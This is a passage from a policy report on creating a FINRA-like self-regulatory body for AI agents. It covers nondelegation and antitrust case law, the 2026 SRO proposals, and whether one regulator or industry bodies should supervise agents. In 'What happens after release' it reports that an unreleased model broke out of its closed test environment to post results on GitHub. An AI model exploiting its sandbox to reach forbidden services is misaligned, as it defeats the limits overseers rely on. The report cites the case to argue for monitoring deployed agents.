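Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers were still self-interested, but government officials now made the decision. Under these two cases, Congress could not let the largest banks set the minimum human supervision of AI agents for every bank, but it could let them propose a minimum to an agency.

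The coal cases left open how much control the agency needs over the private body. The main modern dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, and it could recommend changes but not make them.

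In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. Within six weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, much as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit largely agreed in 2024. The Fifth Circuit accepted in July 2024 that the amendment had fixed the rulemaking problem.

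The Fifth Circuit still objected to the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority could search premises, impose penalties and sue without the FTC's permission, and the FTC became involved only when somebody appealed. The Sixth Circuit had reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to make the Authority get permission first. The courts disagreed about whether an agency controls a private body that it could restrain but hasn't.

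In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the horseracing decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it had just upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates figures and a federal agency makes the decisions. The case gives only limited support for an SRO for AI agents, because the private company that administers the subsidies does not punish anyone. Thomas noted in July 2026 that some courts have indicated a supervising agency must be able to edit an SRO's rules.

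FINRA is a safer legal model than NERC because FERC can't edit NERC's standards. FERC can, however, reject a standard it considers contrary to the public interest, which the FTC originally could not do with horseracing rules.

### Punishment before review

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, brought the main challenge to FINRA's enforcement powers. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA later concluded that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times, charging customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm.

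FINRA's expulsion of Alpine would have taken effect before the SEC considered the case, and Alpine could have gone out of business while it waited. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held at an early stage of the case that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed, but let the proceeding continue. FINRA then changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion takes effect only after SEC review.

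Individuals can also suffer while they wait for the SEC to review a decision. FINRA barred Frank Black, the owner of a small brokerage, for life in a case that included charges of false testimony and fabricated documents. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred for the four and a half years it took to decide, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina in *Black v. SEC* (2026). The SEC then set aside the bar, partly because FINRA had handed over its notes too late, and FINRA later dropped the charges that the SEC had sent back. The district court dismissed Black's constitutional challenge because an appeals court had to hear it.

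In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, a lawyer for brokers calls SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on a record that FINRA compiled. Black's case is a counterexample, but a review that comes after four and a half years offers little protection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that a statute for AI should set deadlines for agency review and allow interim safeguards during an appeal.

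If a firm's agents were paying forged invoices, the SRO could not reasonably let them continue for months while an agency considered the case. As an interim safeguard, it could order the firm to pause those agents for a few days without restricting the rest of its business. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning depended on the severity of expulsion, so a short pause would be easier to defend in court. A three-month ban on running any payment agents might put a payment company out of business, so it should wait for the agency's review.

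### How a private body could become part of the government

Alpine also argued that FINRA exercises government power and that its officers must therefore answer to the president. Judge Beryl Howell rejected that argument on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims and said the remaining claim, about the right to a jury, belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

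Howell applied a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about the passenger railway Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue public aims and permanently keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. FINRA meets neither condition, and Howell wrote that "the question is not close".

Whether an SRO counts as private affects the rights of the people it accuses. A few weeks after Howell's ruling, a FINRA hearing officer relied on it in a case against Jeffrey Stanley, whom FINRA had accused of failing to supervise part of his firm's business. Stanley wanted a jury and claimed that adjudicators employed by FINRA were biased. FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026) held that the constitutional rights to a jury and to due process do not apply, because FINRA is private.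 FINRA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but courts have repeatedly reached it too.

An SRO for AI agents could fail the Amtrak test more easily than FINRA. Brokers founded FINRA's predecessor, whereas Congress might have to create an AI body, as it did in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices auditors. The statute calls the board a private corporation, but the SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government. A safer approach would be to let firms found the body and have an agency certify it, as FERC did with NERC. The government should not appoint a majority of the directors.

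### Presidential control

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. A statute had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected such officials. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

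An agency that approved rules for AI agents and heard appeals would also exercise executive power. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) applies the ruling to FERC and notes that the Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors in a separate case. That exception rests on the need to keep politics out of monetary policy and would be hard to extend to AI.

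Thomas therefore looks to the SRO's private board for independence, since the president cannot fire its members. But that independence would be limited, because under the nondelegation cases the agency must be able to reject the board's rules and probably to rewrite them. A president who thought a limit of 20 agents per supervisor was too strict could tell the agency to change it, and fire the agency's leaders if they refused. The board could still decide what to propose, and its examiners could continue to enforce whatever rules remained.

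The board's legal position is also less secure than Howell's ruling suggests. She decided Alpine's case two months before *Slaughter*. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, argues that FINRA enforces federal law without properly appointed officers, so both FINRA and an AI version of it would be unconstitutional. *Slaughter* gives this argument some support, because the Court said that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. But the Court was discussing an agency, and it said that it was not defining the limits of that power. It also noted that Congress has chartered private bodies such as the Boy Scouts without necessarily giving them executive power.

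An SRO would be a private organization like the Boy Scouts in its legal form, but it would do regulatory work like the FTC's. Under Howell's approach, a court would start with the legal form and consider who created the body and who appoints its directors. If higher courts instead start with what the body does, the SRO's best defence would be that the agency overseeing it makes every final decision. That defence is stronger if the agency actually reviews the SRO's work.

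More rulings are likely. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, another challenge to FINRA was before the D.C. Circuit in 2026, and two more brokerages sued it in Delaware in April, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026).

### Why an agreement to supervise agents could be illegal

Nobody has to obey a voluntary body, so it avoids most of these constitutional problems. Its main legal risk is antitrust. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private parties who win can collect three times their losses. If competing payment companies all agreed to employ one supervisor for every 20 agents, a customer could argue that they had agreed to keep costs and prices high.

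The companies would answer that supervision prevents harm. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Four years later, the broadcasters' argument that limits on advertising served viewers also failed.

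A supervision rule would be easier to defend than a ban on price bids, because firms would still set their own prices. Courts usually weigh a joint safety standard's benefits to competition against its harms to competition. Firms could defend the standard by showing, for example, that customers would not trust payment agents without it. Their case would be weaker if the standard were stricter than its purpose required, or if they agreed to stop doing business with anyone who ignored it.

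Letting companies vote on standards also creates risks. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court refused to shield the leading steel conduit maker from antitrust liability. Companies that sell software for supervising agents could be tempted to use the same tactic against a rival's product.

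A statute can remove much of this risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that investors could not use antitrust law against the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. But in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court let two Texas dealers sue after the exchange cut off their private telephone connections to its members without explanation or a hearing, a decision the SEC had no power to review. Agency supervision therefore helps an SRO defend against antitrust suits as well as nondelegation challenges, though Congress could prevent years of litigation by writing an explicit antitrust exemption.

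#### Shelter under the Defense Production Act

Without a new statute, existing law offers partial protection. A 2004 law lets standards organisations avoid triple damages by notifying the government, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies that join one can use it as a defence in an antitrust case if they acted within its terms. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

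The Act sets strict conditions. The president must find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials must monitor the companies' meetings.

The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement on testing models that could attack a power grid would probably qualify. An agreement on how retailers supervise agents that pay invoices would be much harder to justify. The Act therefore suits developers better than deployers, and even for developers, an agreement would bind only the companies that signed it.

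### What the statute should contain

| Feature | Reason | Could it exist without Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployer above a set size must follow the rules. | Firms that want to cut supervisors would otherwise stay out. | Only in places. FINRA can already bind brokers, and the government can set terms for its contractors. |
| An agency approves every rule and can rewrite it. | Courts have rejected private rules that officials could not change. | An agency could review voluntary standards, but its approval would not bind other firms. |
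| The agency can enforce the rules itself and discipline the SRO. | This would help answer the Fifth Circuit's objection in the horseracing case. | No. |
| Expulsions and long bans wait for agency review, which has a deadline. | Alpine could have closed before review, and Black waited four and a half years. | The SRO can delay its own penalties, but it cannot make an agency hear appeals. |
| The government does not appoint most of the board. | The SRO would otherwise risk becoming part of the government. | Yes. |
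| Antitrust law does not apply to making and enforcing approved rules. | Rivals would be agreeing on a cost that affects their prices. | Partly, through the Defense Production Act. |

Some supporters want to start with what the executive branch can do alone. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy proposes that the administration begin with a voluntary body for developers of the most advanced models. He calls compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge" and would make any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

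Thomas would also have the government buy AI only from developers that meet standards approved by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Federal agencies could write a similar condition into contracts with firms that run agents for the government, such as those that process payments or benefit claims. A contractor would have to supervise its agents to keep the work, but the condition would not apply to a retailer with no federal contracts.

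## What self-regulatory bodies for AI have been proposed, and would they cover agents in use?

Most proposals for an AI self-regulator would regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, mainly by testing those models before release. They would not cover a retailer that runs agents, and none of the detailed proposals would set a minimum level of human supervision for any business that runs them.

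### Private regulators that compete

An older proposal would have several private regulators instead of one. In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that ordinary statutes and court rulings are poor tools for controlling AI. Governments have therefore turned to technical standards bodies, but many of the choices involve values, which experts have no special right to settle. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

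*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system of private regulation that companies could choose to join. Those that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The system would regulate each company rather than each model, because developers change their models almost weekly. A California bill, SB 813, took up this exchange of oversight for legal protection. In the version The Dispatch describes, the state's attorney general would license the private regulators.

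An SRO like FINRA differs from both because its members help govern it and can't choose another regulator. Letting companies choose their regulator might produce better tests, but it also lets them leave a strict regulator for a lenient one. The government would have to catch lenient regulators by checking their results. Thomas objects that the government would need to run its own tests to do this, duplicating the regulators' work. Checking results would be even harder for the supervision of agents, since a firm can cut its supervisors years before anything goes visibly wrong.

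### The 2026 designs

Thomas proposed a single SRO for AI in April 2026. AI companies gained a reason to want one that June, when the government imposed export controls that froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

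The same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, a Bloomberg article, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

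| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Treasury plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, until the agency adopts a better test | Developers of frontier models, perhaps using the same threshold at first | Developers whose models reach benchmark scores set by the body | Unclear |
| Funding | A levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
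| Supervising agency | A new one built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among other options | Federal, but not named | SEC |
| Board | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three | Independent and industry members | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Unclear |
| Trigger | Tests before a model is deployed, even inside the company, and audits throughout its life | A developer's attestation before each major release, and an annual audit | Review up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Vetting of models, by unknown methods |
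| Sanction | The SRO can order more tests or monitoring. The agency can suspend a model or impose large fines. | None specified | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Unclear |

In April, Thomas proposed making the Frontier Model Forum the SRO, giving every member company a board seat and charging the companies fees. By July he preferred elected industry seats and a levy on computing power, partly so that no single developer could use its vote or its money to steer the body.

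The Treasury plan is the only one reported to give a role to some firms that use AI. It would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley set safety standards jointly. But Wall Street's reported concern was AI-assisted hacking, not how banks supervise their own agents.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of 2026. The voluntary accord that the companies signed in September did not create such a body.

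### Government-led alternatives

Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the government a larger role. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would also require annual outside audits and enforceable consequences for companies that break the safety and reporting rules. It opposes blanket protection from lawsuits, in conflict with SB 813.

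OpenAI's evaluator would thus be a public body with less power over a release than Hassabis's private one might eventually have. CAISI would also need more stable leadership. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

### What happens after release

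OpenAI's experience shows why a test before release may not be enough. Kahn recounts that the company gave an unreleased model long-running internal tasks. In one case, the model received conflicting instructions about where to post its results, including an instruction to use GitHub, which it could not reach from its closed test environment. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment, then posted the results on GitHub.

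OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. The company concluded that it had to monitor whole tasks, because an agent can combine harmless-looking steps into something harmful. It also recommended user oversight and ways to interrupt an agent.

Thomas's proposal covers models in use most fully. His SRO's examiners would audit how developers monitor their models after deployment, and could order repeat offenders to monitor more strictly. OpenAI would have developers report serious safety incidents involving deployed models. Hassabis would include tests for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, but he devotes only one sentence to the period after release, about fixing critical vulnerabilities.

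Google would leave widely used AI applications mostly to existing law. It supports "meaningful human oversight" of important employment decisions, but not as part of the FARO's job.

Suppose a retailer uses a model that has passed every test, then cuts the number of people supervising its AI agents from 210 to 21. Under any of these designs, the developer would still comply, and no examiner would have a reason to visit the retailer. The regulator might learn of the cut only if an agent caused an incident serious enough for the developer to report.

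FINRA itself comes closer to covering agents in use than the proposed AI bodies modelled on it, because brokers must already supervise the business they use agents for.

#### What the designs would need

Thomas's plan already contains one duty for deployers. A business that ran an open-weight foreign model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Congress could require a similar statement about how many agents each supervisor watches. To turn his SRO into one that could enforce a supervision minimum, Congress would also have to make larger changes:

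- Whether the rules bound a business would depend on what its agents did, such as how much money they moved, and not on the computing power used to train a model.
- Duties would continue for as long as the agents ran, and a firm would have to report a large cut in supervision.
- Examiners could inspect deployers' logs and send their agents test payments.
- The SRO could pause one deployer's agents. Suspending the model would also punish every careful business that used it.
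- Deployers would have seats on the board, as would people whom agents' mistakes could harm.

These changes would make the SRO much bigger. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, few enough for examiners to know each company well. If the SRO covered 5,000 deployers and examined each every three years, it would conduct about 1,670 examinations a year, compared with FINRA's 970 in 2025. It could hire auditors for much of this work, at far less than the $1 million a year Thomas budgets for an AI engineer.

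### Would the industry control its own regulator?

In a September letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for SROs but not as a substitute for public oversight. Steele worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

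Supporters can answer that a supervised SRO only drafts the rules, and the agency decides. But Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit an SRO's rules, so whoever writes the draft has a lot of influence. He also argues that technology companies already shape policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least make them do so through a public process.

His other reply is that rivals want each other inspected. That is a good reason to expect members to support equal enforcement, but not to expect them to support strict rules. If agents' mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, every member could gain from a low minimum for supervision that applied to all of them.

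FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows how members can share an interest in weak enforcement. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore usually at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. The NASD was responsible for policing these dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so and made it give outsiders more power on its board.

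Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority. If the SEC agrees, FINRA, which inspired these proposals, will lose its public-majority requirement, a safeguard that Thomas and Hassabis both want to copy.

Thomas's method of choosing the board could let industry members gain a majority. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the other independents. On a board with 12 independent and 10 industry members, five industry members could therefore block any candidate. If three independents left and the industry members blocked every replacement, the independents would be outnumbered ten to nine. The statute could prevent this by letting the supervising agency fill any seat left empty for, say, three months. These appointees would have to remain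 a minority so that the SRO stayed legally private.

#### Who pays the people who check

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to how credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies to rate the bonds and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating.

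The comparison weakens the case for competing private regulators more than the case for a single SRO, because a company can't replace a single SRO. It also applies to Google's proposal, under which developers would hire their own auditors. Companies could fix problems before the auditor finished its report, and the final report would be confidential. An SRO could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself.

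Nguyen and colleagues propose that money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, AI companies fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This arrangement would protect the standards from the companies' influence, but someone would have to supply the outside money, and if it came from Congress, Congress could cut it.

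They also recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously, because a test result can become outdated when the model changes. If these measures applied to deployers, they would come close to a supervision rule.

### Small firms

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would exclude almost no one. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier.

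These replies work for developers but not for deployers. Under the illustrative payment rule, a supervisor costs $69,000 a year, so the firm with 210 supervisors for its 1,000 agents would spend about $14,500 a year per agent. A shop with three agents would still need someone on duty at all hours, which would take 4.2 full-time staff and cost about $97,000 a year per agent. The shop could avoid most of that expense by pausing its agents at night or sharing supervisors with other shops. A rule that allowed neither would give large firms a considerable advantage.

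### Starting with volunteers

In Kahn's piece, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said Hassabis's plan lacked a clear route from voluntary to mandatory rules. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective and robust, but he set no date and did not say who would decide.

From 2004 the SEC oversaw the parent companies of the largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme that the banks could leave. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to emergency sales. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme and said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because the SEC ran the programme itself, the programme is evidence against optional rules more than against SROs.

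Compulsory rules do not guarantee tough enforcement either. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

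The Cato Institute has nearly the opposite concern, that the government would gradually take over. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead regulation while the government held its power in reserve. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over SROs in 1975, and Cato argues that an AI body would likewise come under more government control and acquire the delays it was meant to avoid. Cato would leave testing to private bodies but have a federal agency make decisions such as whether to suspend a model, or at least promptly review the private bodies' decisions. The delay may be smaller than Cato fears, since SEC review accounted for little of the six and a half years that FINRA's supervision rule took.

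Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory create a government agency with an SRO's flexible pay, industry funding and fast procedures. He doubts Congress would, because it has never given a direct regulator all three.

### Where Congress stands

The idea of an SRO has some support in Congress. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Republican senator Dave McCormick as one of the idea's backers. But much of the legislative work in 2026 focused on placing duties directly on developers.

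In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day, the same maximum that Congress set for power grid violations in 2005.

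Senate negotiators considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, the day of the White House accord, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

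Individual senators also tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. The Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Congress was still divided over binding rules in early December.

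The most important unsettled question in these talks for the supervision of agents may be whether Congress will override state law. If Congress overrode state rules for businesses that use AI and replaced them only with duties on developers, those businesses could have fewer obligations than before. The coalition's letter asked the Senate to let states keep stricter laws.

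## Should one body cover all agents, or one body each industry?

FINRA and NERC know whom to examine because trading securities and running a power grid are recognisable kinds of business. But the same AI agent may trade shares, book travel and edit code. A regulator for one industry would see only part of that agent's work, while a regulator for all agents would have to understand every industry that uses them.

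### Who would be a member

A self-regulator for agents could draw its members from the developers of the underlying models, the businesses that deploy agents, or the companies that provide agents with computing and payment services.

| Members | Whom the body could exclude | Supervision failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A developer, by stopping it from supplying a model. All its customers would lose the model too. | A deployer that cuts its supervisors, and agents built on open-weight models from non-members |
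| Deployers | A single firm, by stopping it from running some or all of its agents | Consumers who run their own agents, and firms too small to register |
| Computing and payment providers | A cloud company or card network. These could in turn cut off deployers by contract. | Approvals that nobody read, agents on a firm's own computers, and harmful actions that involve no payment |

Developers are the easiest to find, and recent laws in California and New York place duties on the largest ones. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such laws may not cover highly capable agents from smaller companies. Even a law that covered every developer would do little about a retailer that runs its agents without human supervisors.

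Banks and cloud companies could give examiners independent records to compare with a deployer's logs, but these companies can't tell whether an approver read the request. Excluding a large cloud company would also be hard, because thousands of careful customers depend on it. A statute could require these companies to hand over records and carry out orders to stop an agent, without making them members.

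That leaves deployers as the best choice. They employ the supervisors, and a regulator can stop one firm's agents without punishing anyone else. But deployers include almost every kind of business.

### The case for industry bodies

The illustrative payment rule's $10,000 approval threshold would hold up many routine trades at a brokerage. In a hospital, it would miss some of the worst mistakes, since a $12 drug order can kill a patient. People who know an industry are more likely to choose sensible thresholds and to know when stopping an agent halfway would be dangerous.

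Some industries also already have examiners and penalties. FINRA can inspect a brokerage and expel it. The Joint Commission, a private accreditor, inspects most American hospitals, and Medicare accepts its approval as evidence that a hospital meets federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can choose government inspection instead, but few could stay open without Medicare's money.

An online clothes shop has no equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission can sue it for deceiving customers, but nobody routinely inspects how it runs its business.

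### The case for a single body

A single body could cover businesses such as clothes shops and require every firm to keep its logs in the same format. The US government has not achieved similar uniformity among its own agencies. Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official, said in August that they had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

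A single body would also need fewer specialists, who are scarce and expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues report that senior technical jobs at the EU's AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000, while METR pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. A team of about 30, the size of METR's staff, would cost $6 million to $10 million a year at METR's technical salaries. Ten industry bodies with a team each would spend $60 million to $102 million and compete with each other to hire the 300 people they needed. Checking logs takes less expertise than testing frontier models, so the actual difference in cost would be smaller, but each body would still need somebody who understood how agents fail.

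### One faulty agent at three firms

Suppose a brokerage, a hospital and an online clothes shop all use the same agent. After a model update, it sometimes repeats an action when a confirmation is slow to arrive. The brokerage's agent sells a customer's shares twice, the hospital's orders a second dose of a drug, and the shop's refunds a customer twice.

If only industry bodies existed, the first two firms would have some protection. The brokerage's automated controls should catch repeated orders, and FINRA could punish the firm if they didn't. A pharmacist might notice the extra dose, and the hospital's accreditor could ask why the agent was able to order it. Nobody would examine the shop, so the double refunds could go on for months. FINRA and the accreditor would each know of only one error, so neither would have much reason to suspect the update.

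A single body could search all three firms' logs for repeated actions by the new model version and warn every other user. But if it then ordered every firm to pause the agent at once, the shop's customers would wait a day for refunds, while the hospital's patients might miss their medicine. And if it had applied the $10,000 threshold to every industry, all three errors could have fallen below it.

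### The EU's general law

The European Union has one AI law for all industries, but it links to the rules of particular industries. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for use in eight areas, such as education, and safety components of certain regulated products. Under the Act, existing financial supervisors generally oversee the high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services. A bank can meet its duty to monitor such a system by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

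Under the Act, the three firms could have very different duties. Trading shares and refunding customers are not on the list of high-risk uses. The hospital's agent might be high-risk if it counted as part of a medical device. Classifying systems this way is difficult even for experts. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 percent could not be clearly classified, although it predates the Act's final text.

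General-purpose agents are harder still to classify. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other documents point to such uses. If a hospital adapts the agent for an excluded use, the hospital takes on the provider's duties. A provider can therefore shift much of the responsibility to its customers by drafting its documents carefully.

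Enforcement is divided too. National authorities generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, but the AI Office takes over when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Two similar agents could therefore come under different regulators because one developer built its own model and the other used another company's. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that one central body pool the information regulators collect.

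The EU has also had to change its timetable:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

If one general body covers all agents, every industry may have to wait while it writes standards that suit them all. Late technical standards were a key reason the EU delayed some of its AI rules. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates for marking content, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* gives the date for stand-alone systems.

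### American work on a common standard

Google would divide AI by how powerful the model is and leave everyday uses to existing laws, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. This principle works for fraud, but no general law requires a clothes shop to have a person check its refunds, so existing law would not require a check when an agent makes them.

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, adds that most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution, while several companies may contribute to a harm involving AI. For example, the developer and the shop both contributed to the double refunds, because the developer changed the model and the shop failed to notice the result. Google associates everyday uses with less capable models, but a shop can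 rent a frontier model to handle its refunds.

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched a programme to develop standards for AI agents in general. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also planned workshops for healthcare, finance and education, according to *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*. A body working on general standards therefore still wanted to hear from industries separately, though about what hinders the adoption of AI rather than how to supervise it.

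NIST has made the most progress on identity. In August, its *Back to the Future* warned that people often share their own passwords with agents, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. In the sample log entry for a supplier's invoice, employee 0417's approval would prove little if the agent could log in as that employee. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

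The work is still at an early stage. This autumn, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was seeking comments on the project's scope in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. A shop would still need another way, such as the card networks' registers, to identify a stranger's agent at its checkout.

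NIST warns of approval fatigue and acknowledges that standards for this problem may not exist. It has not proposed an approval threshold. One option it mentions is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance.

### A common baseline with industry thresholds

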